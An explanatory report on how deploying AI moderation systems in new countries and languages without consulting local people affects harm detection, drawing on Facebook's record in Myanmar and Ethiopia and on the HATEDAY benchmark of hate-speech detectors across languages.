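# Deploying AI Systems in New Countries and Languages Without Consulting Local People: Effects on Fairness and Harm Detection

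## What does it mean to deploy an AI system without consulting local people?

Companies that build AI systems usually design and test them in one or two countries and then offer them in many more. A filter for abusive posts, a chatbot or a program that reads medical scans may work well where its makers live but badly where people speak another language, insult each other in other ways and depend on different courts, newspapers and clinics. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates the risks that come from what a model can do from those that arise once institutions use it in a particular society. On this account, the same model can pass every safety test at home and still do harm abroad. The people best placed to foresee such harm live in the country or have studied it, but companies often launch without asking them.

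Much of the evidence about the effects of deploying AI systems without consulting local people comes from content moderation, the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-known example.

### Deployment, stakeholders and consultation

Deployment means making an AI system available for real use in a given country or language. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, uses the word this way in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead defines a "deployer" as an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, so a hospital that buys a scanning program is the deployer even if another firm made it. In the OECD's sense, the company that releases the product usually decides whether to deploy it. That decision can be as small as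 adding a language to a menu or leaving sign-up open to the whole world.

A stakeholder is anyone whom a system affects, whether or not they use it. A woman whose neighbours circulate threats against her on a social network has a stake in its moderation even if she has never owned a phone. Local experts are people who know the place through work or study, such as linguists, journalists, doctors and the staff of rights groups. Some of them are also affected, but the roles differ, because a linguist can explain what a slur means while people targeted with it know what tends to happen next. BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), a guide for companies that build generative AI, makes the same distinction and notes that, under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard on the subject, a company that cannot reach everyone affected should turn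 to reasonable alternatives, such as independent experts and civil society organisations.

Consultation means asking local stakeholders and experts about a system, in a process that can change what the company builds or launches. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from a European centre for non-profit law, sorts an organisation's dealings with stakeholders into listening, collaborating and communicating. Only the first two normally count as engagement, since communication mostly serves to inform or persuade. The OECD adds the conditions that the company gives people truthful and complete information and that they can respond before it makes a major decision that may affect them. ECNL uses "consultation" for a weaker practice, in which participants give their views but have no control over the result, and would prefer companies to share ownership of the decisions. The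 broader definition covers both practices, provided that participants' answers can change what the company builds or launches.

Several ordinary business activities, such as translating an interface, can be mistaken for consultation. Translation gives users text in their language but doesn't gather their views. *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin, 2026) describes platform policies that are written in English, translated into Spanish and then imperfectly adapted to Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. Quechua speakers receive these rules without having had a chance to point out which kinds of abuse the rules leave out.

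Hiring local staff gives a company local knowledge, but those staff may have no influence over its decisions. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, observed in 2024 that regional offices often handle sales and operations while policy and responsible AI teams sit at headquarters, so a person who complains of harm reaches an employee who can do little about it. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Arabic, Quechua and other languages, including some who had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Some interviewees said that diversity efforts often stop at recruitment, after which new colleagues work to priorities centred on English. Even a local employee with a real say over the launch would depend on the company for a salary and could not speak for everyone affected.

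A team can collect local data without consulting local people. Researchers building a speech system for Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, had 24 hours of recordings. Community members told them that using the voices of speakers who had died would be inappropriate, and the finished collection came to 3.46 hours. A team that only collected data would have kept all 24 hours. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) cites the episode as a case of a community's values shaping a technology.

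It is less clear whether a survey counts as consultation. BSR regards user research and product testing as the most feasible way to hear from stakeholders at scale, and a survey can form part of a consultation. But a survey of users leaves out people who do not use the product, and the users who respond are answering questions the company chose. If they can answer only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", they cannot report a danger the company never thought of.

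### When consultation can happen

A company can consult local people at any time from the first idea for an AI system to long after launch, but what it can still do with their answers depends on when it asks.

| Stage | What local people can contribute | What the company can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch | Whether ethnic tension, an election or weak courts would make the product dangerous | Everything, including the launch itself |
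| Writing rules | Which insults, threats and stereotypes do damage there | What counts as a violation |
| Labelling data | What a post means, and to whom | What the system learns to flag |
| Testing | Which posts and dialects a fair test must contain | Settings, staffing and the launch date |
| Monitoring | New slang, new targets, harms that nobody reports | Settings, staffing and features, for the future only |
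| Appeals | Why a particular decision was wrong | That decision, and the rule behind it if someone looks for patterns |

Advice is more useful early, when acting on it means redoing less work. If a community names a new category of insult before labelling starts, someone only has to add a line to the instructions, but afterwards people have to go through the posts again. ECNL tried its framework with the chat platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam, and in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* it also concludes that people should be involved while ideas are forming. ECNL is not a neutral judge of its own framework, but the case for early advice does not depend on its pilots.

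Advice gathered before launch also becomes outdated, because local people can't predict which words others will later use to spread hatred. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), and in 2022 with a phrase from a popular song.

A company may consult seriously at one stage and not at all at another. Meta (2024), which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it seeks out the people most affected and relevant experts whenever it revises its Community Standards, the rules for what users may post. It holds these conversations in private, usually does not name the participants, and decides for itself which views are most persuasive. This account covers the wording of rules that apply worldwide, and does not show whether anyone asked people in a given country about the launch, the labels or the tests.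 The OECD acknowledges that a very large firm with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to engage stakeholders at several stages of each, and that engagement on a single product may be practical only where the risk is high.

### From post to decision

Following one post through a moderation system shows where local knowledge enters it. When a user publishes a post, a classifier, a program that gives each post a score or label, estimates how likely it is to be hate speech. Hate speech is an attack on people because of a characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or caste, though platforms and laws differ on the exact definition. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then uses the classifier's estimate to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

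Thresholds determine what happens to a post once a classifier has scored it. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers with two thresholds. A post that scores above the lower one goes to a reviewer, and a post that scores above the other, which is very high, is removed automatically. With invented figures, a post that scores 0.97 out of 1 might be removed at once, and one that scores 0.70 might go to a reviewer. A post that scores 0.30 would stay up, and no person would review it unless somebody reported it. Even a reported post may not get human review, since Meta resolves some reports automatically and its reviewers take the potentially most harmful content first. Users who disagree with a removal can appeal.

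The reviewers mark which policy a post violates. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that these labels improve the programs that search for similar violations.

Companies often adjust their moderation systems. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and that for less severe violations the company would wait for a user's report before acting. In March 2026 Meta was introducing more advanced AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that people remain in charge of policies and the most consequential decisions. The 98% figure measures reach, and Meta gave no error rates by language alongside it.

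A system or reviewer can make two kinds of error, leaving up harmful content (missed harm) or taking down a post that breaks no rule (wrongful removal). Suppose a small platform has 100 hateful posts, and its classifier flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The 20 harmless posts it flagged may become wrongful removals, and the 40 hateful posts it missed are missed harm unless a user or reviewer finds them.

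Raising the threshold usually means fewer posts are wrongly flagged but more hateful ones are missed. If the classifier now flags only 40 posts, 38 of them hateful, precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 38%. Which version is better depends on which error is worse. The Carnegie Endowment makes this point about a program that predicts tuberculosis, whose makers must decide whether it is worse to alarm a healthy patient or to miss a sick one. For hate speech, the answer may well vary by country. People who have seen online threats lead to attacks might accept more wrongful removals than people who rely on a platform to publish what their newspapers cannot.

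Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can hide both problems. Suppose the small platform has 10,000 posts in total, so that prevalence, the share of posts that break the rule, is 1%. The first classifier made 60 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.4%, even though it missed two in every five hateful posts. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Kayyali warns that a platform could advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall.

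Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain, because someone must read a sample of unflagged posts and recognise the hateful ones that the system missed. A Tamil specialist in the study by Shahid and colleagues gave the example of "shuttlecock", a derogatory word in India for Muslim women who wear the burka. A labeller who takes it for a remark about badminton won't count the post as hateful, and measured recall goes up. A lack of local knowledge can therefore both cause a failure and keep it out of the statistics.

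### Three explanations for failure

When an AI system fails in a new country, it may be because nobody with influence over the system knew what harm looks like there. Consulting local people is the direct remedy, and it can be cheap compared with building the product.

In other cases, the company knew about the problem, or could easily have found out, but did not pay for enough reviewers, labellers and engineers. Local people can tell such a company what it lacks and may persuade it to delay deployment until it has hired enough staff, but fixing the problem still requires money.

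The third possibility is missing data. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Swahili, with about 100 million speakers, and Tamil, with about 80 million, are both low-resource. The remedy is to gather, label and share data, or to choose methods that need less of it. The Carnegie Endowment gives an example that doesn't involve language. Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it set priorities for road repairs, but existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads, and more than 95% of Tanzania's roadways are partially paved dirt roads. This gap could be identified without consulting local people, and researchers addressed it by labelling a set of Tanzanian roads by hand and training a new algorithm from scratch.

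Actual failures seldom result from only one of the three shortages, mainly because all three have a common source. A company that expects little revenue from a country has little reason to hire reviewers there, buy data or spend months talking to people. One specialist interviewed by Shahid and colleagues, a former Meta employee, said that the safety team put the United States first and linked this to where the revenue came from.

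The shortages also cause one another. A language with few reviewers has few labels, and a classifier trained on few labels performs poorly, which looks from outside like a lack of data. Poor language-identification software can in turn lead to poor labelling. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because its tools could not route posts to the right people, so it lacked local knowledge despite having local staff. Some data are scarce only for people outside the company. Industry practitioners in the study had easy access to users' posts, while academic researchers faced closed interfaces and, in TikTok's case, a research programme open only to the United States and Europe.

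Even the standard term "low-resource" mixes these explanations together. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 research papers on "low-resource" languages and found that the label could refer to political and economic constraints, to a shortage of speakers, experts or devices, to missing data and tools, or to a community's lack of say over the technology. Someone who reports that a classifier failed "because the language is low-resource" may therefore mean any of the three causes.

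The interviews by Shahid and colleagues are good evidence of how these causes connect, because they come from people who build such systems, but they cannot show how much each cause contributed to a particular failure. Knowing that a company consulted nobody and that harm followed does not show this either, because the same company had probably also hired too few people. Better evidence comes from comparisons that change one thing and keep everything else the same, such as having labellers from the community under attack and labellers from outside it review the same posts on the same budget. Without such a comparison, researchers can still ask what local people could have told the company that it did not already know, and whether it had the staff and data to act on the answer.

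## What happened on Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia?

In Myanmar, people who knew the country spent almost five years warning Facebook before the worst violence, so it is possible to trace what the company could have learned from them and what it did with the information. The record for Ethiopia, where war broke out in November 2020, is thinner and more disputed. The company changed its name from Facebook to Meta in 2021.

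### How Facebook grew in Myanmar

Military governments had kept Myanmar almost entirely offline. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), an investigation based on company messages, interviews with former content reviewers and more than 1,000 abusive posts. In 2013 the government opened the phone market to foreign firms. The price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and operators attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook had 7.3 million active users there in 2015 and 18 million in 2018, in a country of about 50 million people.

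Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how phones generally came with the Facebook app installed and shopkeepers often set up customers' profiles. After decades of censorship, many people treated what they read on Facebook as reliable news, and the government used it for official announcements. A former head of Telenor Myanmar, one of the operators, told Reuters that the free access was entirely Telenor's idea, although in July 2016 Facebook and the state telecoms agency launched free services of their own. Facebook could gain millions of users in this way without ever discussing whether to enter the country. Until 2015 it offered them only an English interface, and the form for reporting abusive posts was also in English.

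These users arrived as hostility towards Muslims was rising, especially towards the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people of Rakhine State in the west. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) traces the group's loss of citizenship, free movement and schooling to decades of state policy. Two waves of violence in Rakhine in 2012 displaced more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya.

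### Five years of warnings

In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, of the Myanmar technology group MIDO, raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. A year later Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying at Stanford, raised it with a vice-president at the company's headquarters in California. Callan left with introductions to a project for spreading internet access and to staff who dealt with civil society, but to nobody "who could deal with the actual problem".

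In spring 2014, activists, researchers and Facebook employees set up a private Facebook group to discuss such cases. One member had reported a post that called an aid worker in Rakhine a traitor to the nation, and Facebook had replied that the photo broke no rule. The activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the report had covered the photo but not the words above it.

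That July, a false rumour that Muslims had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, setting off riots in Mandalay that killed a Buddhist man and a Muslim man. Members of the private group had tried to warn the company in the preceding days but heard nothing back, according to *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang that Amnesty International draws on. The authorities then blocked Facebook. When Matt Schissler, an academic in the group, wrote to a contact at the company about the block, he got an immediate reply.

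Facebook responded to the riots by translating its rules into Burmese and supporting a local campaign against hate speech. For the campaign, it issued stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. An activist involved later told Amnesty that Facebook's ranking software counted the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying a post and showed it to more users. If so, the campaigners, who knew their society well, still needed information about the software that only Facebook could have given them.

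The warnings became more explicit in May 2015, when David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon called Phandeeyar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the company risked playing the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Madden repeated the comparison in January 2017. In June 2017 Victoire Rio, also of Phandeeyar, asked a visiting delegation for a faster way to report emergencies. The delegation said ordinary reports took six hours on average. Rio and colleagues tested this and found that most reports that got a response took more than 48 hours.

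Much of this timeline comes from the activists, but Facebook doesn't dispute the substance. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, conceded to Reuters that it had been too slow to respond to concerns from civil society and academics. Local people in Myanmar did advise Facebook, mostly on their own initiative and sometimes in meetings they had requested. Some employees listened, but no process obliged the company to act on what it heard.

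### Who could read the posts

To act on the advice, Facebook would have needed people who knew Burmese. The figures below come from Reuters and Amnesty, except the last, which Facebook published.

| When | Facebook users in Myanmar | Reviewers who knew Burmese |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hundreds of thousands | 1 |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | 2 early in the year, later about 4 |
| 2016–17 | 10 million in 2016 | Not disclosed |
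| Spring to mid-2018 | 18 million | About 60 at a contractor, 3 in Dublin |
| November 2018 | No new figure | 99 |

Frenkel and Kang give a much lower number for April 2018: five. Their count may leave out contractors, but this can't be confirmed because Facebook would not tell Reuters how many Burmese speakers it had worldwide. The company has never given a number for 2017, the year of the worst violence.

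On these figures, there were about 1.8 million users per reviewer in late 2015. Before 2015, most reviewers of posts from Myanmar worked in English. One former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that when the team saw possible hate speech in a language they didn't understand, they said so and left Facebook to solve it. Former reviewers also said they had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, though Facebook says it sets no quota.

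The contractor's moderators in Kuala Lumpur earned roughly $850 to $1,000 a month. Wages for 100 of them would have been about $1.2 million a year, and Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. Recruitment, training and management cost more than wages, and suitable people were apparently hard to find in Manila. Even so, Facebook had heard by 2014 that it was missing dangerous posts in Burmese, and it could afford to hire more people to read them.

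### Zawgyi, Unicode and a banned word

Facebook's software had trouble with Burmese as well. Computers store text as numbers, using an encoding that assigns a number to each character. Nearly every country uses the same encoding, Unicode. But most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, an ad hoc encoding that assigns the same range of numbers differently, so text typed in one looks garbled in the other.

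Zawgyi also lets people store a single word in several ways. A vowel can come before or after its consonant without changing what appears on the screen. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an account by its engineers, compares this to "cat" and "cta" looking identical to a reader. A classifier processes the different versions as different strings. If it was trained on threats written in Unicode, it may fail to recognise the same threat from a Zawgyi phone. Adding Zawgyi examples to the training data only partly helps, because they are spread over many spellings, with few examples of each. The clash of encodings therefore worsened the existing shortage of labelled data in Burmese.

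To fix the encoding problem, Facebook's engineers trained a model on public posts whose encoding they already knew, so that it could estimate whether a sequence of numbers was more likely to be Zawgyi or Unicode. Facebook then converted everything to Unicode before running its classifiers. Very short comments remained difficult because they contain little text for the model to analyze. Facebook introduced this process in about autumn 2018, a year after the worst violence, using a tool that Google had made freely available.

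Local people would have identified this problem at once. Publishers in Myanmar often wrote the same post in both Zawgyi and Unicode, so anyone who read Burmese pages could see that something was wrong. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped the government report posts to Facebook after the Mandalay riots, told Reuters that officials first had to translate the posts into English. But Facebook needed engineers to fix the problem, and it assigned them late.

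A year after the violence, Facebook's translation tool still translated a Burmese call to kill every *kalar* in the country as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook pointed out that it detected hate speech with a different system, so the mistranslation doesn't show how well its classifier worked. But a Facebook official acknowledged that the company's detection systems also struggled with Burmese script.

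*Kalar* is a word for people of South Asian origin that many Burmese speakers use as a slur against Muslims. It also forms part of ordinary words, including those for "chickpea" and "chair". When Facebook acted against the slur in 2017, it also removed harmless posts. Richard Allan, then a vice-president of the company, acknowledged in *Hard Questions* (2017) that it had struggled to enforce the policy, which was meant to cover attacks on people but allow innocent uses. Burmese is normally written without spaces between words, so a search for the slur will also find it inside longer words.

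Any Burmese speaker could have predicted this error before the ban took effect. It is the clearest case in Myanmar of a failure that consultation alone could have prevented, at almost no cost. The ban also missed some real attacks. In August 2018 Reuters found posts online that used the word while calling for the extermination of the Rohingya, including one from 2013.

### The violence of 2017 and the company's response

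On 25 August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts, killing 12 security personnel. Within hours, the armed forces began operations that spread to hundreds of villages, where they killed and raped civilians and burned homes. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by mid-August 2018. The UN mission called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

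Hatred continued to circulate on Facebook during and after these operations. In September 2017, chain messages meant to set Buddhists and Muslims against each other spread across the country through Messenger, Facebook's chat service. Mark Zuckerberg later said the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

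The UN investigators had the same experience as ordinary users. They reported a post four times that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with them. People commenting on the post were demanding the person's death, but Facebook answered each report by saying that the post broke no rule. The investigators got it removed several weeks later through a personal contact at the company, and months afterwards they found at least 16 copies still in circulation.

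On 27 August 2018, the day the mission published its findings, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief, the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, CyberScoop reported. Facebook had already commissioned a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a product or business may affect people's rights, from the non-profit BSR. BSR interviewed 60 people in Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees, between May and September 2018. Facebook paid for the work, and BSR kept editorial control.

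BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and the company agreed. BSR also concluded that Facebook alone could not solve the problems of a country with weak legal protection and deep ethnic tension. Its recommendations included adopting a human rights policy, consulting local groups more, publishing figures for Myanmar and preparing for the 2020 elections. A commentator on the international law blog Opinio Juris called the assessment "anodyne" in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) and thought the press had been too quick to treat it as an admission of guilt. The assessment's greater weakness was that it came in 2018, too late to influence how the company entered the market, as an assessment on this scale in 2013 could have done.

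Facebook made real improvements in Myanmar. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), by Facebook product policy manager Alex Warofka, lists 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, a team of engineers and policy staff dedicated to the country, and a new rule against misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. Its systems found 63% of these before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage covers only the posts that Facebook acted on, so it does not measure how many hateful posts the company missed, and it would rise if users gave up reporting.

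More recent evidence suggests that the gains were partial. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 Facebook posts that its researchers judged serious enough to justify restriction under international law. After a month, either Facebook or the users who posted them had removed 57%. The researchers reported the remaining 100, and Facebook took down three. After appeals, 36% of the original posts were still online. The sample was not random, and it excluded the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately. More than half of the posts in the sample attacked the Rohingya.

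### How much violence did Facebook add?

Activists warned Facebook repeatedly, very few of its reviewers could read the posts, and it acted late. The UN mission left open how many people would have escaped death or expulsion if the company had acted earlier. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its more careful written report that August, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

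There are good reasons for that caution. Hardly anyone in Myanmar was online during the violence of 2012, and the mission found that the organisers had spread hatred through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. An army under central command carried out most of the killings of 2017. It did not need Facebook to give soldiers their orders, and it had a long record of similar operations against other minorities.

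The army evidently thought Facebook was worth the effort. According to Human Rights Myanmar, UN investigators later reviewed about 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017, on 43 pages, and concluded that coordinated campaigns on Facebook were part of a strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya. Rio argued in a 2020 study that it is difficult to tie particular posts to the killings, but that years of propaganda on the site help to explain why the public overwhelmingly supported the crackdown. This view seems the most defensible. It treats Facebook as one of the conditions that made the crackdown easier for the army, without estimating how much it contributed.

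Amnesty International goes further and concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses, because its software promoted hateful posts as well as hosting them. Part of its evidence is internal research from 2016, which concluded that Facebook's own recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. That research concerned German political groups, and most of the other leaked documents date from after 2017. This evidence makes it likely that the same thing happened in Myanmar but does not measure it. If Amnesty is right, more reviewers would have solved only part of the problem, because they would have been removing posts that the ranking software had already spread.

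Better evidence on the effect of propaganda exists for Rwanda. Amnesty cites a study that found 65–77% more killings in villages that could receive a hate-radio station than in villages that could not. A similar estimate for Myanmar would require comparing places that differed in little besides access to Facebook, and none of the inquiries had such a comparison.

### Ethiopia

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government and its allies fought forces from the northern region of Tigray. Only about a tenth of Ethiopians used Facebook, a much smaller share than in Myanmar. The company had its recent experience in Myanmar to learn from and had already placed Ethiopia among the countries most at risk.

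Facebook was also warned before the war in Ethiopia. In July 2020, after the murder of the singer Hachalu Hundessa set off deadly unrest, the digital-rights organisation Access Now published an open letter urging Facebook to act against incitement. Amnesty found in a 2023 report on the conflict that Meta had received repeated warnings from Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts and had not taken sufficient measures, according to Addis Standard's *Amnesty International exposes Facebook's role in human rights abuses in Ethiopia*.

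When the war in Ethiopia began in 2020, Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. Elizabeth Culliford and Brad Heath of Reuters reported this in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* (2021), citing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed that year. In another of the documents, described by CNN's Eliza Mackintosh in October 2021, employees warned that March that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that existing countermeasures were not enough. Haugen told the British parliament that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages. The company did not publish how many of its reviewers could read each language.

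Meta said it was already improving. It told Reuters that it now had technology to detect hate speech in both Amharic and Oromo and had hired more people who knew the languages. In November 2021 it announced that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, and had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. As in Myanmar, that percentage doesn't account for the hate speech Meta missed.

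Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region, was one of the people attacked on Facebook in those months. In October 2021, users posted his name and photograph and accused him of crimes and of supporting Tigrayan forces. His family says the accusations were false. His son Abrham reported the posts through Facebook's ordinary reporting form. On 3 November, a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him dead outside the house. Eight days later, Facebook told Abrham that it had removed one of the posts for breaking its rules. The family says another was still online in December 2022, when Abrham and others sued Meta in Kenya.

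Abrham holds Facebook responsible for the death. Meta says that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, and that it employs people with local knowledge and reviews posts in Ethiopia's main languages. The public record does not show whether the killers had seen the posts, or whether they would have found Meareg without them, since colleagues and neighbours already knew where he worked and lived. It does show that Abrham, who had the local knowledge to see what the accusations could lead to in Bahir Dar that autumn, reported the posts to Facebook while Meareg was still alive. Facebook agreed that one of them broke its rules, but only after the killing.

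Facebook had been warned of the danger in Ethiopia, as it had in Myanmar. The warnings about Ethiopia came from outside groups and the company's own staff, but in 2020 Facebook lacked classifiers and enough people to act on them. Nobody appears to have published a study of the platform's effects in Ethiopia before the war. In December 2021, more than a year after the fighting began, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, recommended that the company commission an independent study of those effects.

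## How well do automated detectors find hate speech in different languages?

A detector can find nearly all the hateful posts on a platform and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because hateful posts are rare. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in one language in a day, and 3,000 of them are hateful. A detector with 90% recall would flag 2,700 of the hateful posts. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 997,000 posts, that would add 19,940, and only about 12% of the flagged posts would be hateful.

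Suppose the detector does worse in a second language, with a recall of 60%, and wrongly flags 5% of non-hateful posts. It would flag 1,800 hateful posts and 49,850 others, so its precision would be about 3.5%. A reviewer would find about one hateful post in every 29 flagged, compared with about one in every eight in the first language.

Many test datasets hide this difference because they contain a far higher share of hateful posts than a real platform does. On a test set of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, the same two detectors would have precisions of 98% and 92%. *BengaliSent140* (Islam and Roy, 2026) merges seven Bengali datasets into one with 139,792 texts, 49% of them hateful. Researchers have a practical reason to build datasets this way, since labellers might read hundreds of random posts before finding a hateful one. But precision on such a dataset is a poor predictor of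 precision on a live platform.

### A random day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on a random sample of real tweets. They started with the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and left out retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. Three trained people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the study used the majority label. "Offensive" covered insults and swearing that did not attack anyone as a member of a group. All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

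On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The team used the tweets to test publicly available detectors, including open-source classifiers and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for abuse. It also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, two relatively small large language models, which are general text models that can be instructed to judge posts. Social media companies have their own detectors, which may work better, but the companies do not let outsiders test them this way.

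The team scored the detectors by average precision, which does not depend on where a platform sets its threshold. Calculating it involves sorting the posts from highest score to lowest, finding at each hateful post the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful, and averaging these shares. For example, if the hateful posts in a list of ten are first, third and sixth, the shares are 100%, 67% and 50%, so average precision is 72%. A detector that put every hateful post at the top would score 100%, while a long list in random order would score about the same as the prevalence of hateful posts, which is less than 1% in most of these samples.

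Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on functional tests, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the real tweets. A functional test is a set of short sentences that researchers write to check particular abilities, such as telling a threat from a harmless use of the same words. The table shows how the best detector for each sample of real tweets scored on those tweets and on academic datasets.

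| Language or country | Academic datasets (%) | Real tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 6.5 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| United States | 58.9 | 12.3 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 |

The best detectors averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The Turkish score comes from Perspective, which does not officially support Turkish but outperformed the open-source Turkish classifiers. The best detector did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples.

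Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much hate speech reviewers would find if they read only the tweets that the detectors scored highest. Reviewers who read the top 1% would find only 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Those who read the top 10% would find 70–90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. In English, the top 10% came to 5.1 million tweets a day.

### What the detectors got wrong

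Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. They made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample, and in Arabic, English and Portuguese they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the list. Insults and hate speech share much of their vocabulary, and insults are far more common. In Portuguese there were 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one, so a detector that mislabels even a small share of insults as hate speech will flag mostly insults. Some neutral tweets also scored highly because they quoted someone else's hateful remark.

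The hateful tweets that detectors missed had different targets from the ones they found. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the missed tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Academic datasets contain relatively few political attacks, but in HateDay these were among the most common kinds of hate, and they made up 66% of the hate in German. However, many platforms do not count attacks on political groups as hate speech.

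Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups attacked in the real tweets. Detectors scored higher where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The number of labelled examples was not significantly related to the score. Twelve samples are too few to establish a cause, but the result suggests that collecting more posts of the same kind may help less than finding out which groups people in a country are attacking. Local people can often identify those groups before anyone labels a post.

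### Why scores are hard to compare between countries

Detectors do not always work best in the languages with the most resources, although the averages for European and non-European languages suggest that they do. English has more hate-speech datasets than any other language, but detectors scored far lower in English than in French and Spanish, and slightly lower than in Arabic and Indonesian. Among the English-speaking countries, detectors scored more than three times as high for India as for the United States.

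India leads partly because hate speech is more prevalent there. Average precision rises with prevalence because, when more posts are hateful, a larger share of the posts a detector picks out will be hateful, even if it is no better at telling them from other posts. In HateDay, prevalence was 1.7% in India, 0.5% in the United States and 0.2% in Kenya. The first hypothetical detector, with 90% recall and 2% of other posts wrongly flagged, would have a precision of 44% at India's prevalence and 8% at Kenya's.

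India's 42.9% and Kenya's 9.1% therefore do not show that detectors are worse at judging Kenyan tweets. Dividing each score by the prevalence reverses the order, with India at about 25 times the score of a randomly ordered list and Kenya at about 45 times, but this method favours Kenya because a perfect detector could score 500 times as high as a random list there and only 59 times as high in India. Kenya's sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so its score would change noticeably if a few of them moved up or down the list.

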